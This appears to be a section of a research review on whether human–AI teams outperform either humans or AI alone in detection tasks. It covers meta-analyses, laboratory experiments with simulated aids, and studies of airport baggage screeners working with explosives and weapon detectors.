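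The researchers simulated the AI, making it right on 19 of 20 ordinary items but only 3 of 10 items from two difficult groups, such as clouds that resemble glaciers. Its accuracy was therefore 73% (22 of 30) on every task, but they told participants it was 90%.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI answers and warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Satellite images | About 90% | 73% | No significant change |
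| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

On satellite images, people were much more accurate than the AI, but working with it made no significant difference to their overall accuracy. Cabrera and colleagues think there was little room to improve. Participants gained about five percentage points on the ordinary images and caught many of the AI's mistakes on the difficult ones without any warning. The overall result suggests that a human advantage isn't enough to produce complementarity. The gap in skill was about 17 points on satellite images and only eight on birds, which fits the theory that a much weaker partner has less to add. With 25 people per condition, though, the experiment could easily have missed a gain of two or three points.

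The bird result, which Vaccaro and colleagues use as their example of complementarity, depended on the warnings. The confidence intervals in the original paper imply that people who saw the warnings gained about 14 points on reviews and eight on birds, which matches the team scores of 69% and 90%. People who saw only the AI's answers made no significant overall gain on any of the three tasks. On two similar woodpecker species, they did worse than people with no AI, apparently because they trusted the AI's answers. Unexpectedly, the warnings in the review task didn't help people correct the AI's failures, but people who saw them relied on the AI more for ordinary items, where it was nearly always right.

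### Explanations and confidence displays

Developers often display an AI's confidence, or an explanation of how it reached its answer, to help users judge that answer. Neither made a significant difference in the pooled data. Teams trailed their better member by 0.25 with explanations and 0.21 without, and by 0.12 with a confidence display and 0.29 without. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers give these features less attention.

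There is good reason to expect explanations to have little effect on average. Cabrera and colleagues cite several experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. The extra agreement helps when the AI is right and hurts when it is wrong, so the average effect can be near zero even if the explanations changed many decisions. Confidence scores have a similar weakness, because they help only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong.

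The average also comes from comparing different experiments. Experiments with explanations may have had harder tasks or stronger AI than those without, and a single yes-or-no label groups a highlighted region on an image with a list of suspicious words in a review. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that the effect of explanations depends on other features of an experiment, but they had too few studies to check. For confidence displays, the difference of 0.17 favors showing them and the intervals are wide, so the data don't rule out a modest benefit. Experiments that change only the display are a better test of both explanations and confidence displays.

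### Whether people had a chance to learn

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (first released in December 2025, current version August 2026), Berger, Burton and colleagues re-analyzed the same 74 papers and identified one feature that might matter, which is whether participants had any opportunity to learn when to trust the AI. Most had none. The typical experiment was one session of 30 cases with no practice, and participants never found out which of their answers were right. Only ten of the 74 papers included *outcome feedback*, in which people saw the correct answer, usually after every case.

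Without feedback, teams tended to do worse than their better member (g = −0.17), but with feedback they tended to do slightly better (g = 0.12). The estimated difference is 0.34, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.69. Berger and colleagues call this evidence tentative. Their *Bayes factor*, which measures how much better the data fit a model with an effect than one without, is only 2.4.

The result is stronger for experiments with explanations. Teams that had explanations but no feedback performed worse than their better member (g = −0.31), while teams that had both tended to perform better (g = 0.30). The Bayes factor for these experiments is 21. In experiments without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations are useful mainly to people who can check over time whether they accompany correct answers. If so, the near-zero average for explanations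 in the original meta-analysis combined a harmful effect with a helpful one.

This finding rests on only 24 comparisons that had both feedback and explanations, all from four papers. The tasks in those papers were predicting reoffending, judging product reviews and answering law-school test questions, labelling images, and classifying pictures of leaves and livers. The interval for teams with both features runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so these teams may not outperform their better member. The authors attribute 98 comparisons to the ten feedback papers, but their list of each paper's contributions adds up to 68.

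No experiment in the set gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so something else about the feedback experiments may explain their better results. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis 12 times, each time adjusting for one of the features that Vaccaro and colleagues had examined, and the direction of the result stayed the same. That is reassuring, but several differences acting together could still explain the result. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development, in *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams*, called the earlier verdict on teams "overly pessimistic", a claim the data support only as a hypothesis worth testing.

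It would be useful for imagery agencies to test whether feedback helps their analysts. People learn from feedback when it is accurate and quick, but an analyst who reports a launcher may wait months for confirmation or never get it. An agency could provide feedback by mixing images with known answers into analysts' work.

### Newer experiments with generative AI

The original meta-analysis stops in mid-2023, before most experiments with chatbots and other generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI alone, using AI agents to find papers, decide which qualified and extract the numbers. By October 26, 2026, the agents had collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, nearly all of them new.

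Teams again beat humans alone (g = 0.53) but fell short of the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18). Excluding eight outlying experiments reduces the shortfall to −0.20, which is still statistically significant. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included a score for the AI alone. The others could show only augmentation, meaning that the team beat the human alone.

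The automated method seems reliable enough to estimate a broad average. A second AI agent, from a different developer, agreed with 90% of the decisions at the first screening and 83% of those after a full reading. It found no wrong figures in a sample of 30 papers. The checks the researchers did themselves were just as small, and the researchers warn that different models can make similar mistakes.

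The update does not support the idea that teams were steadily getting better at complementarity. However, it doesn't directly continue the earlier trend, because it covers different tasks and excludes conventional image detectors, such as those that draw boxes around vehicles. Neither review covers experiments with those detectors since mid-2023.

Better AI may also improve a team's performance less than the AI's own scores suggest. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people who worked with Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, did significantly better than people alone. GPT-4o scored far higher than Llama when each model worked alone, but the gap was much smaller when people worked with them. If the same happens with detectors, each improvement in a detector will make it harder for the team to match the detector alone. Both models date from 2024, so the experiment doesn't reflect current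 AI.

### How far the averages apply to imagery analysts

The results behind the −0.23 average vary widely. Vaccaro and colleagues put their heterogeneity at 97.7%, meaning almost all the variation comes from real differences between experiments rather than chance in who took part. They estimate the variance of the true effects at 1.19, a standard deviation of about 1.1. If those effects follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie between about −2.4 and 1.9, and roughly 42% are above zero. Knowing which member is stronger narrows this range only a little. Even where the AI is better alone, the same calculation implies that about a third of teams beat it. With that much spread, an agency can't use the average to predict the result for its own analysts.

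Results differed between the most relevant subgroups. Teams roughly matched their better member in tasks with images (g = 0.07) but fell well short of that member in tasks with a yes-or-no answer (g = −0.53). Deciding whether an image contains a launcher has both features, but the researchers examined each feature separately, so their tables give no figure for the combination.

Working conditions also differed from an analyst's. According to Berger and colleagues, all 370 comparisons come from laboratory or online settings, and no participant had to handle a second task at the same time. The average shortfall was the same for experts and non-experts, but the experts included doctors judging medical cases, while the people who sorted the satellite images were online workers. The experiments were also too short to reproduce the rarity of real targets. If one image in 1,000 contained a launcher,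 a participant who saw 30 images would have a 97% chance of seeing no launchers.

Average scores can also hide the errors that matter most. In Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, one referee objected that people supervise AI in high-stakes work mainly to catch its rare failures, and that comparing average performance misses this benefit. Vaccaro and colleagues agreed and added a discussion of such errors. Their pooled scores still measure average performance, so they don't show whether a human reviewer is worth keeping to catch rare failures.

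Finally, the averages mostly describe experiments in which AI advised a person. Three experiments instead divided the work in advance, and in two of them the team did better than either the person or the AI alone. In one, a model classified the images on which its predicted accuracy was higher than a person's, and people classified the rest. Accuracy was 84%, against 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. In another, physical therapists gave an AI feedback on particular features of a patient's case, and the AI then made the assessment. Accuracy was 93%, against 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. In the third, people edited summaries drafted by an AI, and the results were worse than the summaries people wrote themselves.

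The average effect for these three experiments is positive (g = 0.22), but the interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, so a substantial loss is also possible. In the 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams with some division of labour performed significantly better, relative to their better member working alone, than teams without it. They did not correct for the many comparisons they made, and they call for controlled experiments to test whether dividing the work caused the improvement.

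## Laboratory experiments with volunteers on detection tasks

The experiments in the meta-analyses differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell why one team beat its AI and another didn't. Psychologists who study detection aids avoid much of this problem by faking the aid. They choose the images, so they know which ones contain a target, and they write the aid's answers, so they decide how accurate it would be alone. Volunteers then do the task with and without the aid. In most of these experiments the same people do both, which removes differences in skill between groups.

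Results of this kind go out of date slowly. When a volunteer makes poor use of advice from a 93% accurate aid, we learn something about how people respond to advice, regardless of what real detectors could do at the time.

### A 93% accurate aid and a screen of coloured dots

Bartlett and McCarley ran three experiments with 113 volunteers at Flinders University in South Australia. Each image was a square of blue and orange dots, and the volunteers had to say which colour was dominant. Each dot had a 52% chance of being that colour. The volunteers imagined they were geologists sorting a fictional mineral, with an aid that tested each sample's chemistry. The researchers drew the aid's evidence at random from two bell curves, one for each colour, so its errors had nothing to do with how the dots looked. This made the volunteer and the aid independent judges in the theory's terms, which gives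 a team its best chance of outperforming either alone.

After practice, each volunteer judged 100 images alone and 100 with the aid. The researchers told the volunteers that the aid was right 93% of the time, showed them its answer before each image, and told them after each image whether their own answer was correct. In two of the experiments the aid also gave a rating of its evidence, and in one of those two the volunteers won and lost points. Neither the ratings nor the points made a clear difference.

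The aid helped in all three experiments. With orange counted as the target, the hit rate rose from about 82% to 90%, and the false alarm rate fell from about 14% to 9%. Overall accuracy rose from roughly 84% to 90%, but the aid alone scored 93%, so the teams did better than volunteers alone but worse than the aid alone.

They also fell well short of what was possible. The results imply an average d′ of about 2.2 for the volunteers alone and 2.7 with the aid, whose own d′ was 3.0. Optimal weighting would have given about 3.7, or roughly 97% correct. Bartlett and McCarley compared the teams with seven rules for combining two judgments:

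| Rule | Predicted d′ minus the teams' actual d′ |
|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | +1.00 |
| Uniform weighting | +0.92 |
| Contingent criterion, with ideal shifts | +0.69 |
| Yes if either judge answers yes | +0.46 |
| Best decides | +0.29 |
| Probability matching | +0.11 |
| Coin flip | −0.27 |

*Probability matching* means following the aid in a disagreement as often as the aid is right overall, which was 93% of the time here. This is worse than following a superior aid every time. The volunteers' sensitivity was closest to what this rule predicts, and the remaining difference could be chance. But they weren't using the rule, because they leaned towards the aid's answers much less than it requires.

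An answer from this aid favours one colour over the other by about 14 to 1. The volunteers moved their criterion in the right direction, but about half as far as those odds justified. At their level of skill, they therefore overruled the aid when their own impression favoured the other colour by only three or four to one.

These teams fell short despite immediate feedback on every image, which is some evidence against the hypothesis that people mainly need a chance to learn when to trust an AI. But the experiment lasted only about 45 minutes, so it doesn't rule out slower learning. People may also find a machine harder to work with than another person. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (McCarley, 2020) reports that teams with an aid of the same sensitivity used their combined evidence much less efficiently than pairs of people did.

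### Shifting too little, or giving way at random

Two accounts of the volunteers' behaviour fitted the dot experiments equally well. In the first, people always consider the aid's answer but shift their criterion too little (a *sluggish* shift). In the second, they ignore the aid on some images and defer to it on others, regardless of how strong their own evidence is. Bartlett and McCarley preferred the first account because the second fitted only if volunteers' rates of deferring were spread evenly from never to always.

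*Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection* (Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues, 2023) tested the two accounts by making the task easier for some volunteers than for others. The volunteers judged sets of numerical readings with help from an automated aid. The best-fitting model was a mixture in which people switch at random between shifting their decision criterion and deferring to the aid.

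Tikhomirov and colleagues studied how people use an aid rather than whether the team outperforms it, but their answer matters for complementarity. Deferring at random, as in the coin-flip rule, can never lift a team above its better member, whereas a shift that is too small still can, because it reflects how strong the person's own evidence is. Training people to make bigger shifts would therefore fix only part of the problem.

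### Good use of poor aids

*Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2021) reports a later experiment with the dot task, in which volunteers had an aid that was right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. The 85% and 96% aids improved their performance, but the 60% aid didn't. Yet volunteers used the 60% aid almost as well as possible, and they wasted more of the available help as the aid got better.

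A person who is right 85% of the time alone could reach 85.7% with perfect use of an aid that is right 60% of the time, 92.9% with an 85% aid, and 97.9% with a 96% aid. Compared with perfect use, ignoring the aid lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point in the first case and almost 13 in the last. The volunteers gave every aid too little weight, but with the 60% aid this could make little difference to their accuracy.

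Whether these teams outperformed their aid probably depended on the aid. The 60% aid was surely worse than its users and did not improve their performance, so there was no complementarity. The 85% aid was about as good as the volunteers in the earlier dot experiments were alone. If the new volunteers were similar, the improvement probably made the teams better than either the volunteers or the aid alone. With the 96% aid, a team that used it as inefficiently as the earlier teams used theirs would have done worse than the aid alone.

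### Knives in baggage and faces in photographs

Dot tasks are unlike an analyst's work, and teams did worse on more realistic tasks. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task*, Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley (2022) had volunteers look for a knife in coloured X-ray images of luggage. A 93% accurate aid reported in words whether a knife was present. Across three experiments, they varied when the aid's answer appeared, how certain the volunteers could be about what the knife looked like, and how often a knife was present. Performance was similar throughout and was closest to what the coin-flip rule predicts, so the teams presumably did worse than the aid alone.

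Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, found much the same with faces. Their volunteers decided whether two photographs showed the same person, for 84 pairs alone and then for 84 pairs with an aid. Control groups did both halves alone and didn't improve. The researchers based the aid on a real face-recognition system, but that system got all 168 pairs right, so they had to turn some of its correct answers into errors. In the four experiments where the aid answered only "same" or "different", the results were:

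| Aid | Aid alone | People alone | Team | Coin-flip rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very accurate | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% | 86.5% |
| Accurate, accuracy disclosed | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% | 84.8% |
| Accurate, accuracy not disclosed | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% | 83.6% |
| Wrong only on pairs easy for people | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% | 82.9% |
| Wrong only on pairs hard for people | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% | 83.5% |
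| Poor, accuracy disclosed | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% | 64.4% |
| Poor, accuracy not disclosed | 54.8% | 76.0% | 75.0% | 65.4% |

No team did better than both the person and the aid working alone. With the five good aids, people would have done as well or slightly better by tossing a coin whenever they disagreed with the aid. With the poor aids, they did much better than this coin-toss rule by mostly relying on their own judgment, even when nobody had told them how poor the aid was. As in the dot experiments, people can tell that an aid is bad but make too little use of a good one.

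Volunteers scored 82.9% with the aid that failed only on easy pairs, because they overruled many of its correct answers and missed some of its obvious errors. At least 89% of unaided people had correctly judged each pair the aid got wrong. If the volunteers had corrected those errors at the same rate and accepted all the other answers, they would have scored more than 99%.

Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, reanalysed these data with the rules from the dot experiments and again found that the least efficient rules came closest to the teams' actual performance. Other face-matching experiments had similar results. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, the aid helped people most when they had the least time, but the teams still did worse than the aid alone. In *Automated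 face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, volunteers saw a real system's answers, all of which were correct. The answers improved their performance, but nobody got a perfect score, which they could have done by always agreeing with the system.

### Searching for a letter with boxes on the screen

Teams did better in experiments at Sandia National Laboratories. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) showed online workers cloudy grey images of ten letters and asked whether one was a T with a perfectly centred crossbar. The others were similar shapes with the crossbar off centre. In the aided versions, a blue box marked the letter that a simulated detector had picked out, and no box meant that the detector had found nothing.

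Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues report in *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support* that unaided workers were right 79% of the time. Accuracy was higher with every aid, including one that was right on only half the images. The paper discusses the research for inspectors who monitor nuclear sites.

Neither report scores the aid alone on the question that the workers answered. A third of the aid's errors were boxes around the wrong letter in an image that did contain a T. Such a box is in the wrong place, but it still implies the right answer, which is that a target is present. Allowing for this gives a fairer comparison:

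| Images marked correctly | Aid alone, yes or no | Team |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 87% |
| 60% | 73% | 88% |
| 70% | 80% | 91% |
| 80% | 87% | 93% |
| 90% | 93% | 96% |
| 95% | 97% | 97% |

All but the last team clearly beat the aid, and all beat the unaided workers. The comparison with unaided workers is flawed because the teams' workers had a "master" rating for reliable work, which the unaided group did not need. But Matzen and colleagues also ran experiments with ordinary workers, who scored 82% to 91% with a 70% aid, 86% to 92% with an 80% aid and 92% to 95% with a 90% aid when the aid's only errors were missed targets and false alarms. These results look like real complementarity, although the margin over the best aid is small.

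This is probably because a box is easy to check. A volunteer can look inside it and see whether the letter is a T, whereas one who doubts an aid's verdict on two faces can only look again at the same confusing faces. Workers almost never rejected a correct box, so they didn't cancel out their corrections by overruling the aid when it was right, as volunteers did in the face experiments.

### Why people miss what the aid misses

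The workers were much better at rejecting false alarms than at finding targets the aid had missed. In the experiment with master workers, they rejected 94% of false alarms with the 70% aid and 89% with the 90% aid. They found 66% of missed targets with the 70% aid and 52% with the 90% aid. Unaided workers found about 74% of all targets. Workers were therefore less likely to find a target the aid had missed than if they had worked without the aid.

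Workers can check a false alarm by looking at one letter, but to find a missed target they must search all ten with no hint that there is one. Workers who accepted a false alarm answered faster than those who rejected it, so they probably hadn't checked. Workers who overlooked a missed target generally took as long as those who found it, which suggests that they did search.

Gastelum and colleagues conclude that people catch a smaller share of an aid's errors as the aid improves, but the evidence is mixed. The master workers fit this pattern, but each saw only four missed targets and four simple false alarms with the 90% aid. Among ordinary workers, the decline was often too small to distinguish from chance, and in two of the experiments they caught more false alarms with a 90% aid than with a less accurate one. Even when people catch a smaller share of errors, fewer errors can go uncaught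 with a better aid. Master workers overlooked about four of the 12 targets missed by the 70% aid, but only about two of the four missed by the 90% aid.

Warning people to watch for targets the aid missed had no clear effect. They did better when told that correctly identifying the images without a target mattered most. They then found 36% to 51% of the missed targets, depending on the aid, compared with 20% to 30% when the instructions asked for accuracy on every image. Matzen and colleagues think this instruction made people search the images that had no box.

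### Should detectors miss less and alarm more?

Gastelum and colleagues advise developers to lower a detector's threshold and accept more false alarms, because people reject false alarms more easily than they find missed targets. The letter experiments partly support this. When the aid was 70% accurate, ordinary workers scored 91% if its errors were all false alarms and 83% if they were all misses. When the aid was 90% accurate, the difference was one percentage point.

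In those experiments, however, avoiding one miss added one false alarm, whereas a real detector searching for rare targets adds far more. The launcher detector described earlier finds 90 of 100 launchers in 100,000 images and produces 4,995 false alarms. Lowering its threshold until it finds 95 launchers would, with the same d′, produce 9,990 false alarms, which is 999 more for each additional launcher found.

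Suppose analysts behaved like the master workers with the 90% aid. They would have found about half of those five launchers even without a box, so the lower threshold would help them find two or three more. If they accepted 11% of the additional false alarms, they would also file about 550 more false reports. Real analysts would probably become more sceptical after so many false alarms, but they might then dismiss some correct alerts too. Matzen and colleagues cite an experiment by Dixon and others in which people did two tasks at once. An aid prone to false alarms harmed their performance more than one prone to misses, because they had to check every alert. They also made more mistakes on the alerts that were real.

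However, Bartlett (2018), in *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, found no evidence that false alarms did more harm than misses when volunteers screened simulated baggage with a 95% accurate aid. Which error does more harm seems to depend on the job. Lowering the detector's threshold makes sense where people can dismiss a false alarm at a glance and missing a target would be very harmful. Gastelum and colleagues expect nuclear inspectors' coworkers to help weed out the false alarms. This may be realistic, but it uses up the time the detector was supposed to save.

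### Is there a minimum accuracy for a useful aid?

In 2007, Wickens and Dixon reviewed earlier experiments and concluded that aids that are right less than about 70% of the time don't help and may do harm. Sandia's result with the 50% aid seems to contradict this, but the other experiments mostly don't. The 60% aid in the dot task and the 54.8% aid in the face task neither improved performance nor measurably harmed it, so the evidence is stronger for the claim that such aids don't help than for the claim that they may do harm.

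The Sandia result is less of an exception than it looks, because "50% correct" means different things in different tasks. An aid that is right half the time about whether two faces match is no better than chance. Sandia's 50% aid put its box on the T in 32 of the 72 images that contained one, whereas a box placed at random would land there about one time in ten. The aid was a mediocre detector, but it still gave plenty of information about where to look. The comparison was also between master workers and ordinary ones, and the ordinary workers never used an aid below 70%. With the 70% aid, the ordinary workers' average scores ranged from 80% to 91%, so some groups gained almost nothing over the unaided group.

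No single accuracy cut-off seems likely to apply to every task. An aid that is right 60% of the time is nearly useless to someone who is right 85% of the time, but it would help someone who is right 60% of the time, provided their errors were independent. Where targets are rare, an accuracy cut-off means little, since a detector that never raised an alarm would be right on 99.9% of the launcher images.

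### Low stakes, common targets and invented errors

The volunteers had little reason to try hard. Matzen and colleagues paid $2 for the task and excluded more than a third of their unaided group, most of them for clicking more or less at random. The points in the dot experiment didn't clearly improve people's use of the aid, but points are a weaker incentive than being responsible for a missed weapon.

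The volunteers were also not trained for the work. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, another face-matching study, found that people who did very well with the aid tended to be good at matching faces without it. The paper speculates that unusually skilled professionals might therefore supervise such systems better.

Targets were also far too common. In the letter images, 60% contained one, and half of Carragher and Hancock's face pairs were matches. The study with the error-free face system had a lower target rate than most, with mismatches making up only 10% of its pairs, but that is still a hundred times the rate of launchers in the earlier example.

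The invented errors may matter most for the one set of teams that did well. Matzen and colleagues matched their images so that the aid's errors didn't fall on harder ones, which is good experimental practice but makes the aid unusually helpful. Real systems tend to make errors on the images that people also find hard. Carragher and Hancock found that people's accuracy correlated with the real system's similarity scores at 0.56 for photographs of the same person, though only weakly (−0.27) for photographs of different people. Targets that a real detector misses may therefore be harder for an analyst to find than the unmarked Ts were for Sandia's volunteers.

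## Experiments with airport screeners, safeguards experts and face examiners

The volunteers in those experiments had little training for their tasks. Airport screeners train and qualify to find weapons and bombs, and many already work with a detector. An explosives detection system for cabin baggage analyses the material in an X-ray image and draws a red frame around anything that might be explosive. In some countries, the screener then decides whether the alarm is correct. In most, an alarm automatically sends the bag to a second officer for a hand search, according to *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021) from CASRA, a Zurich research centre that also makes software for airports.

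### Bombs inside laptops and kettles

*Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022) reports results from 98 of the 100 professional screeners recruited at an international airport. Each judged 384 X-ray images, with up to 15 seconds for each. Sixteen images showed a bomb built into a laptop or another device, such as a speakerphone or kettle, and 32 showed a gun or knife hidden the same way. A simulated detector drew a frame around 12 of the 16 bombs, a hit rate of 75%, and raised 34 false alarms, a rate of 9%. The researchers told the screeners both rates and gave them 56 practice images with feedback.

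One group of screeners saw the devices in separate trays and had no detector. A second group saw them in trays and a third saw them inside packed bags, and both of these groups also saw the detector's frames.

| | Devices in trays | Devices in bags |
|---|---|---|
| Framed bombs that screeners reported | 58% | 46% |
| Unframed bombs that screeners reported | 40% | 18% |
| All bombs, team (calculated from the rows above) | 54% | 39% |
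| All bombs, detector alone | 75% | 75% |
| Harmless images with a frame that screeners rejected | 13% | 8% |
| Harmless images without a frame that screeners rejected | 9% | 3% |

When the devices were in trays, screeners found significantly more bombs with the detector than without it, which counts as augmentation. But the share of bombs they found with it was about 20 percentage points lower than the share the detector framed by itself. When the devices were in bags, the gap grew to about 36 points. No screeners searched packed bags without the detector, so the experiment can't show whether the frames helped there.

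Screeners complied too little with the detector's true alarms, ignoring 42% of those on trays and 54% of those on bags. Huegli and colleagues also conclude that screeners relied too much on the detector when it raised no alarm, since in trays they missed 60% of the bombs it had not framed, and in bags 82%. This second conclusion is less secure, because a screener who missed such a bomb may have trusted the detector or may have failed to recognise the bomb. Only an unaided group searching the same bags could separate the two explanations.

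Screeners' answers to a standard questionnaire about their trust in the detector didn't correlate significantly with either compliance or reliance, so an airport couldn't use such a questionnaire to find out who ignores alarms.

Packed bags seem to have made screeners more cautious about rejecting an image without making them worse at telling dangerous images from harmless ones. The rates in the table imply that the aided group with devices in trays rejected about 9% of all harmless trays and bags, while the aided group with devices in bags rejected between 3% and 4%. That gives a d′ of roughly 1.4 for the first group and 1.5 for the second, against about 2.0 for the detector. These figures are rough because a false alarm could be a report of any prohibited item, not only a bomb. Still, the team had lower sensitivity than the detector and found fewer bombs.

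### The cry-wolf effect

People who have heard many false alarms may stop responding to real ones, which psychologists call the *cry-wolf effect*. In the experiment with laptops and kettles, 34 of the detector's 46 alarms were false, and the researchers blame this effect for the true alarms that screeners ignored.

CASRA describes an earlier experiment by the same three researchers that tested the idea by giving screeners one of three simulated detectors. The first resembled the machines then in use at airports. The second had the same sensitivity but a stricter threshold. The third represented an airport that switches the detector on for only a quarter of bags.

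| Detector | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Alarms that were real | Alarms that screeners acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Stricter | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| On for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

The share of alarms that screeners acted on almost exactly matched the share that were real. This match alone is not evidence of a cry-wolf effect, because a perfect screener, acting on every real alarm and no false one, would produce it too. However, with the typical detector, screeners dismissed about half of the true alarms on bare explosives, which lack the wires, detonator, trigger and battery that make a bomb. Bare explosives often look like any other organic lump, and screeners working with the detector found fewer of them than the detector alone did.

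The results were different for complete bombs. Screeners know what wires and detonators look like, and they found between 79% and 88% of the bombs whichever detector they had. The two detectors with hit rates of 60% and 21% would have found far fewer alone, but the frames added little to what screeners could do unaided. Across all kinds of target, screeners followed true alarms more often than false ones.

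The design of the 2022 experiment suggests another reason for ignoring the detector's alarms. All 34 false alarms fell on the 48 images that showed a harmless device. The detector framed 71% of the harmless devices and 75% of the devices that contained bombs, so a frame was almost no help in telling them apart. The overall false alarm rate was only 9% because the detector never framed any of the 288 harmless images without such a device.

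A screener who noticed this during practice would have been right to give very little weight to the frames on devices. The screeners did distinguish bombs from harmless devices, which the detector couldn't do. When the devices were in trays, they rejected 58% of the framed bombs and only 13% of the framed harmless devices. The comparison with the detector alone is accurate for these images, but a set with more varied false alarms might have made the screeners look better and the detector worse.

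Screeners at real checkpoints have even more reason to doubt an alarm. Airports test them by projecting stored images of weapons and bombs into scans of passengers' bags, and inspectors try to smuggle dummy items through. Even with these tests, CASRA estimates that only 1% to 2% of images contain real or simulated explosives. At that prevalence, 4% to 8% of the typical detector's alarms would be correct, compared with 11% to 20% of the stricter detector's. CASRA recommends clear instructions on how to respond whenever fewer than half of a detector's alarms are correct, which would apply to both detectors.

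### Sending every alarmed bag to a further search

In *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018) tested three arrangements with screeners at two international airports: sending every bag flagged by the detector to a second officer, letting screeners clear the detector's alarms on the screen, and working without a detector. Sending every flagged bag to the second officer gave the best detection. It also produced slightly more false alarms, though the researchers considered the number acceptable for a working checkpoint.

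The detector made screeners with less than a year in the job substantially better at finding both complete bombs and bare explosives. Experienced screeners were already good at finding complete bombs, so it improved only their detection of bare explosives. Experience may not fully explain this difference, because the staff of the two airports also differed in how familiar they were with automated aids.

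The 2022 experiment allows a rough estimate of what would happen if an airport sent every framed bag for a further search. If screeners had treated the unframed images exactly as they did, the share of bombs stopped would have risen from 54% to 85% with devices in trays, and from 39% to about 80% with devices in bags. Both resulting shares are higher than the detector's 75% because the screeners would have caught some of the bombs it missed. The share of harmless images sent for a search would also have risen, from about 9% to 18% with devices in trays, and from between 3% and 4% to 13% with devices in bags.

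Under this arrangement, the team reports a target whenever either member does. Its d′ would be about 1.95, the same as the detector's, so it would find more bombs by searching more bags, not by judging the X-rays better. The arrangement makes sense because searching a bag further is a much better test than looking at the X-ray again, but it also takes time. CASRA cites computer simulations in which a checkpoint could search an extra 5% of bags without more staff, but considers 20% impractical.

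Screeners still have to look at every image under this arrangement because the detector recognises only explosives. By itself, it would have stopped 12 of the 48 prohibited items in the 2022 experiment. Screeners found the guns and knives, and the frames did not affect how well they detected them.

### Frames in the wrong place

A frame can do harm by drawing the eye away from something else in the bag. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, studied *miscues*, which are frames around a harmless object in an image that contains a gun or a knife somewhere else. The paper reports 115 professional screeners in one place and 112 in another, and analyses 99 of them. The researchers excluded seven for unusually low detection rates, which probably raised the averages slightly.

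Each screener judged 534 images with help from a detector that correctly framed 48 of 64 bombs and drew 32 wrong frames. For one group, all the wrong frames were on harmless images. For another, all were miscues, half on images with guns and half on images with knives. A mixed group had 16 of each.

The share of knives that screeners missed rose by about eight percentage points when the detector produced miscues. Only half the knife images in the miscue group had a misplaced frame, so if those frames caused all the extra misses, the increase on those images must have been closer to 16 points. Miscues had no clear effect on the detection of guns, which are easier to see, when every wrong frame was a miscue.

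The mixed group did just as badly on knives, even though only a quarter of its knife images had a misplaced frame. The researchers suggest that people in the miscue group learned to search the rest of the bag once they had dismissed a wrong frame. In the mixed group, a wrong frame could also mean that the bag was harmless. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly, and differences between the groups could also have contributed.

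The same experiment contains the best result for a screener and detector working together. The three groups of screeners found between 90% and 93% of the bombs, while the detector alone framed 75%. Even if the screeners accepted every correct frame, they must have found at least 60% of the bombs that the detector missed. The experiment had no unaided group, so it can't show whether the teams also found more bombs than screeners would have alone. They may not have, because trained screeners are good at spotting complete bombs.

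These bombs were in ordinary baggage with their wires and detonators visible, and 60% of the frames were correct. In the 2022 experiment, a laptop or kettle concealed the parts, and only 26% of the frames were correct. Either difference could explain why one team did better than its detector and the other did worse. Schwaninger is an author of all four studies, so researchers elsewhere still need to repeat them.

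### Detectors for knives and guns

Newer software uses deep learning to recognise weapons by their shape. FHNW's *Artificial intelligence for more efficient airport security checks* (2024), from the Swiss university where Schwaninger works, reports that red frames around weapons made screeners faster and more accurate in a simulator. The frames helped only with the knives, firearms and sharp tools that the software had learned to recognise. This is augmentation, but the announcement gives no figures and doesn't report how well the software did alone.

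Screeners may need to know what such software can't find, such as pepper spray, which the systems FHNW tested did not detect. But Staufer, Schwaninger and Sterchi (2025), in *Knowledge, mental models, and trust regarding AI for baggage screening*, found that more information about the software can raise trust among screeners who like engaging with technology and lower it among those who don't.

Researchers don't yet know how the frames change a screener's search. CASRA has run an eye-tracking experiment with these weapon detectors, measuring, among other things, how long screeners look at a threat with and without the software. It announced the experiment in 2025 but had no results to report in mid-2026. The results could help explain missed targets by showing whether a screener never looked at an unmarked knife or looked at it and didn't recognise it, since the two problems need different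 remedies.

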